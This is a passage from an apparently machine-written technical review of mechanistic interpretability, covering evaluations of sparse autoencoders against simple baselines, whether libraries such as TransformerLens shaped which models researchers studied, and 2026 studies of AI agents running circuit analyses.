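Sharing trained SAEs saves more compute as models get larger. Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. Each SAE has about 940 million weights. Few university groups could train SAEs of this size for every layer, although most could download one.

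The successor, Gemma Scope 2, provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia lists Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Other groups have also released SAEs, including Fudan University for Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba for its Qwen models and the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B.

Users of a released SAE inherit choices such as its layer, number of features and sparsity. The SAE may also have been trained on a slightly different model from the one they are studying. Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the base model, but researchers commonly apply them to the instruction-tuned version. If a feature seems not to matter in that version, the cause may be the SAE rather than the model.

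### SAEBench's eight tests

Reconstruction and sparsity are easy to measure, but a researcher wants to know whether the features are useful. SAEBench therefore adds several tests to the standard ones:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How accurate and sparse is the reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model label the features well? |
| Sparse probing | Can a few features identify a known concept? |
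| Feature absorption | Do general features have unexplained gaps? |
| Unlearning | Can an edit remove one area of knowledge and leave the rest? |
| Spurious correlation removal | Can an edit stop a classifier from using an irrelevant cue? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does an edit affect one concept and not others? |
| RAVEL | Can an edit change one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, and not others? |

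These tests mainly help researchers choose between SAEs. According to SAELens' guide, Matryoshka SAEs can do best on many metrics but are more prone to feature hedging, in which one feature mixes several concepts. A ranking of SAEs doesn't show that the best one outperforms a simpler method.

Early case studies had suggested that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could be useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes two. In one, SAE features helped remove bias from a classifier. In the other, editing features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. But each study examined a single example, and not all compared SAEs with strong alternatives. Other researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well for the biased classifier.

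### AxBench and simple baselines

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the methods that needed training received 144 examples per concept. The team, which included pyvene's developers, used pyvene for the interventions.

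The detection test measured whether a method could recognise texts that contain the concept. The score was the chance that a text with the concept ranked above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the steering test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it to include the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and any zero made the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using five instructions and measured the result on five others.

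| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
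| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. It takes almost no computation once the activations are available, and it was better than SAEs on both tests.

The two SAE rows suggest that labels caused most of the failure at detection. Choosing a feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did about as well. Better selection didn't help with steering, so labels alone can't explain the failure there. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. The test also favoured trained methods, because their examples came from the label, whereas the SAE feature might never have matched its label.

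### Probing and Google DeepMind's change of course

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, concentrated on detection. They compared classifiers trained on SAE features with ones trained on the original activations, in conditions that seemed likely to favor SAEs, such as when few examples were available. In every condition, logistic regression on the original activations did better on average across the datasets. The SAE classifiers did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a group of other classifiers gave no consistent improvement.

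They also tried tasks that rely less on labels, such as finding misleading patterns or errors in a dataset. SAEs looked promising, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early successes repeatedly disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong alternative, although they had wanted SAEs to perform better.

Google DeepMind, which had released Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts that contain jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training. They used new kinds of jailbreak for the test because they expected a classifier with only a few meaningful features to be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Linear probes on the original activations were nearly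 perfect, and SAEs did worse. The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that a researcher already has good examples of. It is weaker evidence against using them to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, since training a linear probe requires labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues' other tasks were closer to discovery, and SAEs had no clear advantage there either.

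### Evidence from 2026

*Steering LLMs?* is a direct reply to AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that Neuronpedia's labels were at fault, so they labelled features with post tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature on 20 instructions.

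On several forums, SAEs steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, although in AxBench itself LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and SAEs less than 0.2. Prompting still did better. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen only because their activity matched a tag usually also pushed the model towards that tag's subject.

The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting improved on the new labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose a strength for each feature. However, Wu and colleagues state that they chose a strength for each concept in AxBench. The concept rating provides better evidence. On that rating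 alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed, which supports the claim that the features cause what their new labels describe. This finding applies to a small selection of the best-matched features, not to a typical feature.

In a second result from 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether SAEs find the right features. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so the paper used artificial data made from known features. Three of the four SAE types it tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct data well without finding its true features. If two features always occur together, for example, the SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly, and with fewer active features, by storing their sum as a single direction that matches neither feature.

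Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than artificial ones, but the result still shows that good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE's features are good. David Chanin has since added a similar benchmark to SAELens. According to Neuronpedia, the benchmark contains 16,000 synthetic features, so anyone who designs a new SAE can compare the SAE's features with the true ones.

Researchers have continued to train SAEs. Chanin has released SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 even though it had made basic SAE research a lower priority. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included early work by its Fellows on "turn-averaged" SAEs, which, judging by the name, describe a whole turn of a conversation rather than a single token.

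## Testing whether the tools decided what was studied

Interpretability researchers have repeatedly studied the same few models and tasks, such as indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that they ran some experiments and left others out because of what the available libraries made easy. If so, the same people with the same questions, money and hardware would have run different experiments with different software.

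Software can influence what researchers study without making anything impossible. Suppose a researcher needs two hours to prepare an experiment on a model that her library supports, and 20 hours for one that it doesn't. Even if she expects to learn twice as much from the second model, she would learn five times as much per hour of preparation from the first. The same would be true if she spent the extra 18 hours waiting for a GPU, so a test of the claim has to separate the effect of software from other sources of delay.

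### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, made a general version of this argument. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that deep networks require. These networks became practical only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games and animation. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

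Hooker's software examples are closer to the case of interpretability. Until the mid-1990s, the leading languages for AI were LISP and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most researchers who studied them used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because the leading languages suited it.

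A good idea that lacked suitable tools is hard to tell from a weak idea. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. They may have lost out to standard networks because of the chips, or because they are not good enough. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily work out how an idea would have done with different hardware.

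Interpretability libraries are also much easier to work around than chips. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, whereas a researcher can write a PyTorch hook in a few lines. So if the libraries influenced what was studied, they more likely led researchers to favor convenient experiments than to neglect other ideas for decades.

### How software could steer research

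Tools could most directly influence what was studied by changing how much effort each experiment takes. Nanda designed TransformerLens to shorten the time between an idea and a result, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still describes it as a key tool for testing hypotheses quickly without large infrastructure. But in lists of open problems published in the winter of 2022–23, Nanda warned newcomers that searching large amounts of text would need more infrastructure than studying a handful of prompts. If researchers favor easier experiments, those on a few short prompts should be unusually common, although matched prompts also have scientific advantages.

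TransformerLens can also influence what is studied through its list of supported models. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a 2024 study of how a model comes to output either a fact it has learned or a false statement from the prompt. The replication used the original's two main models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and added Llama 3.1 8B, all from TransformerLens. This doesn't show that the researchers wanted a model the library lacked, and if they had, they could have used nnsight, pyvene or plain hooks.

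Tutorials and shared test cases can also influence what newcomers try. TransformerLens' demo notebooks teach patching with IOI-style prompts in GPT-2 small. In his lists, Nanda recommended the library as probably the easiest starting point and suggested IOI or factual recall for several problems. ARENA, a training course in AI safety, later taught nnsight as well. *NNsight and NDIF* thanks Callum McDougall for writing the nnsight tutorial for ARENA 3.0.

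TransformerLens has a gallery of eight research works that used the library, and those with dates are from 2023. At least four of the eight study small or special-purpose transformers, including one that plays the board game Othello and one with four layers and no MLPs. This fits the idea that the library encouraged work on small models, but its developers chose the examples. Nanda is an author of five of the eight, so the selection may reflect his research interests as much as his software.

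The same test cases are still common. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses six tasks for which researchers had already explained a circuit. Three of the circuits are in GPT-2 small and a fourth is in GPT-2 medium. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) includes GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B among its four models, partly because both were prominent in the field.

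Work with ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depends most clearly on existing tools. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so it could test only models that had such features. Bayat Makou and colleagues modelled their California example on Anthropic's study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but used a Gemma Scope feature in Gemma 2 2B. Outside researchers can't read Claude's activations, and training new SAEs would have been a much larger project than steering with an existing one. In these cases the available SAEs probably determined which model people studied, though not necessarily which question they asked.

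### A survey of 184 papers

nnsight's developers tried to measure the gap between the models that researchers study and the best open models available. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed surveys, tutorials, library reports, papers without experiments and anything published before 2019. They also removed papers that studied only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers.

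For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25%. They separately compared the sizes of the models in the papers with those of open models released in the same period.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers since February 2023 whose largest model scored below 40% | 60.6% |
| Median size of released models compared with studied models, 2019–2020 | 2.7 times as large |
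| The same comparison for 2024 | 10.3 times as large |

Stronger open models existed during this period, so the developers argued that a lack of capable models couldn't be the whole explanation. They suggested that engineering and infrastructure barriers may also have contributed.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. All the papers come from the references of one survey, which may favour well-known work on familiar models. But leaving out papers that studied only custom models excludes some of the smallest transformers, such as those in several works in TransformerLens' gallery. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the developers gave them the score of the model closest in size. Papers also take months to write, so one published in March 2023 probably used models from 2022.

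Some large models also score low on MMLU. OPT-66B, the largest model in NDIF's timing test, scores below 40%. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% and needs roughly 15 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it runs on a single large GPU. After its release, researchers didn't need a remote service such as NDIF to study a model that scored above 40%.

nnsight's developers had an interest in the engineering explanation because they were building a tool to close the gap. They did make their data and code available, which allows others to check the figures. But the published measurements cover models and not libraries. A study of GPT-2 counts the same whether the researchers used TransformerLens or wrote their own hooks, so the survey can't show that the software caused the choice.

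### Models and libraries in 2025 and 2026

The survey's sample ends in 2024. Sawant and Krejčí reviewed work from 2018 to 2026 and recorded the architecture and size of the models tested and whether the code was public. A newer count would need this information and the name of the library each study used.

Individual studies give some idea of more recent practice. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits, and then on a circuit in a larger model.

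| Study | Software | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025 | TransformerLens | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Trott, 2025 | Hugging Face's library | Pythia, 14 million to 410 million parameters |
| Haklay and colleagues, 2026 | TransformerLens | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B |
| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | TransformerLens | 84 small transformers, Llama-3-8B |
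| Bayat Makou and colleagues, 2026 | nnterp and nnsight | GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2-13B, Gemma 2 2B |

These examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't give a percentage for the field. The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters, although some open models had a trillion. The last row doesn't fit well with the claim about supported models. nnsight can run far larger models, but Bayat Makou and colleagues used GPT-2 small because they wanted to reproduce the IOI study. Trott also used small models, without an interpretability library.

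### Compute, comparability and ease of understanding

Limited compute explains much of what researchers chose to study. Trott ran 576 model versions on a 2022 Mac laptop, covering four sizes, nine random starts per size and 16 stages of training. The same comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 80 terabytes just to store the weights. Small models therefore allow experiments that large ones don't, such as checking whether a result depends on the random start.

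However, compute can't explain why researchers would choose one model over another of the same size, such as GPT-2 small over a newer model that runs on the same laptop.

One such reason is comparability. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defends its use of GPT-2 small as in line with most existing work, but acknowledges that the model is far smaller than current ones. Developers of new methods also benefit from knowing what they should find. Syed and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Seth and colleagues all tested circuit-finding methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, where they could compare their results with known heads.

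Comparability is a sound reason to keep using a standard case, but it doesn't explain how the case became standard, and software may have helped. Wang and colleagues used an early version of Nanda's library to study IOI, Nanda then turned the task into a tutorial, and later developers used it as a test. It is hard to say how much of GPT-2 small's popularity comes from comparability and how much from the library.

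Using GPT-2 small as a standard case also creates a risk that many papers agree with one another but are wrong about language models in general. Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which models to sample or how far a finding extends to other models. He compares this to a problem in cognitive science, where researchers have relied heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

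Researchers may also choose small models because they expect them to be easier to understand. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) tested this with three kinds of circuit in six models and found that difficulty didn't rise steadily with size. The type of attention predicted difficulty better. Newer models often save memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Circuits in models of this type were concentrated in one or two heads, remained stable across inputs and broke cleanly when the researchers removed those heads. In models with ordinary multi-head attention, where every head has its own keys and values, circuits were more spread out and harder to break.

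GPT-2 small uses ordinary multi-head attention, and the backup heads in its IOI circuit fit this description well. If the result holds more widely, some larger models would be easier to study. Six models are too few to confirm this, because models with different kinds of attention usually also differ in training data and age. The finding also doesn't explain earlier choices, since researchers in 2022 could have expected small models to be simpler.

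### Causal tracing and other experiments without the libraries

Researchers could run experiments that public libraries did not offer, so the tools did not fully determine what was studied. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published causal tracing in February 2022, before Nanda released TransformerLens. They used it to find where GPT-2 XL and other models store facts, and wrote their own code for hooking into the models.

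This is the experiment with noise and restored activations that pyvene's developers later reproduced on the Space Needle prompt. The effect of an activation is

P(answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 5%, and restoring one activation raises it to 35%, that activation's effect is 30 percentage points. Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject and then used this result to edit facts in the model's weights.

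In this case, an experiment influenced the software. Nanda had already helped build Garçon, but he wrote that he had never thought of the technique behind causal tracing until he saw the paper on it. TransformerLens then made the technique easy to use. The idea is older than causal tracing, since pyvene's developers cite work from 2020 for it.

Other lines of research also developed without these libraries. Barez and colleagues write that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Anthropic's researchers had their own tool, Garçon. Other researchers continued to write their own code after the public libraries appeared. *NNsight and NDIF* gives a 2023 study of factual recall by Geva and colleagues as an example.

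These cases show that a determined team can build what it needs, but they are little evidence of how often other people run the same experiment. Researchers developing a new method expect to write code, whereas a student with three months for a project may choose whatever the tutorial covers. The libraries could therefore have strongly affected which experiments became common without deciding which ones researchers invented.

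### Agents that experiment through TransformerLens

In some studies from 2026, AI agents run the experiments, which makes the limits of their tools easier to see. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of components from a known circuit and asked it to explain what each one does. The agent had four tools, all built with TransformerLens:

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
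| Logit lens | The next tokens that an intermediate activation would favour if the model stopped there |
| Activation patching | The change in output when a component's activation comes from another prompt |
| Attention patterns | The positions that a head attends to |
| Token positions | The prompt's tokens with their numbers |

In each round, the agent studied the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could write new prompts, such as IOI sentences with a different verb. Across all the tasks, it made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis.

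The tools limited what the agent could discover. According to Haklay and colleagues, the patching tool replaces the output of one component. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit by removing three name mover heads together, an experiment the agent's four tools don't support.

The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but it did no better overall than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results instead of choosing its own experiments. Perhaps choosing experiments helped little because the agent had only four tools. Claude may also have remembered the published findings, and Haklay and colleagues found evidence of this for at least one task.

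The agent had only a small set of tools, but some of its disagreements with the human explanations revealed problems with those explanations. One study had classified head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

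Khan and colleagues gave their agent, HyVE, more freedom. It had helper functions built on TransformerLens for reading activations, removing components and patching, but could also write its own Python code. They left IOI, a shared test case for comparing methods, out of the benchmark because agents trained on the literature might have memorised the answer.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role for a component | Correct description of the task | Code runs without an error |
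|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five possible roles would score 44%, so the scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests of its hypotheses but produced the most code errors. An agent that can write its own code isn't restricted to a fixed set of experiments, but it may still have difficulty running the ones it designs. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six.

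Other designers deliberately prevent agents from going beyond the tools, so the software determines what gets studied. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the main agent is instructed never to invent new tasks. It coordinates two other agents, one that extracts SAE features and one that explains them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that carry out SAE research on their own.

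Agents also make it possible to run the comparison that Hooker considered difficult. Researchers could have the same agent study the same circuit many times, vary the helper functions at random and count how often it designs each type of experiment. If adding a patching function led to more patching, even though the agent could always have written the code itself, the tool would have caused the change. The result would apply to agents, though, and their habits partly reflect what human researchers wrote about their own tools.

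### A before-and-after comparison

For human researchers, the best opportunity is the release of TransformerLens 3 in April 2026. It added many architectures at once without making the models smaller or GPUs cheaper. A test could follow these steps:

1. Choose models that had been public for at least a year before the release but that version 2 didn't support.
2. Match each with a model of similar size and age that version 2 did support. Neither should have ready-made SAEs.
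3. Count how many interpretability papers studied each group in the 18 months before the release.
4. Leave out the first six months after it, because many papers from that period were already under way, and count the next 18 months.

With N for the share of papers on the newly supported models and S for the share on the models that already had support, the effect is

(N_after − N_before) − (S_after − S_before)

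Suppose the share of papers studying the newly supported models rises from 2% to 6%, while the share studying the others falls from 10% to 9%. The effect is 4 − (−1) = 5 percentage points. The count should include papers regardless of which library they used, if any. Otherwise, a researcher's switch from nnsight to TransformerLens would look like new interest in a model they already studied.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

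| Main reason for earlier choices | Expected result for the newly supported models |
|---|---|
| The list of supported models | A clear rise compared with the matched models |
| Limited compute | No effect, because the matched models are the same size |
| Comparability | Little change until a well-known study uses one of them |
| Ease of understanding | No effect, because the models themselves haven't changed |

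The main difficulty is that developers may add support for models that are already becoming popular. The papers should therefore be counted by month, since a rise that began before April 2026 couldn't have come from the release. It would also help to ask researchers which models they considered and why they rejected them, because published papers rarely mention experiments that weren't run.

The same method could test the effect of ready-made SAEs. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 are better cases for this than Gemma 2 2B, because David Chanin released SAEs for them after the models came out. Google released Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope on the same day in July 2024, so researchers never had that model without its SAEs. The test of supported models needs 18 months of papers after the release, and those won't all be out until April 2028. If use of the newly supported models has grown no more than use of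 their matches by then, lack of support probably wasn't what had kept researchers away from them.
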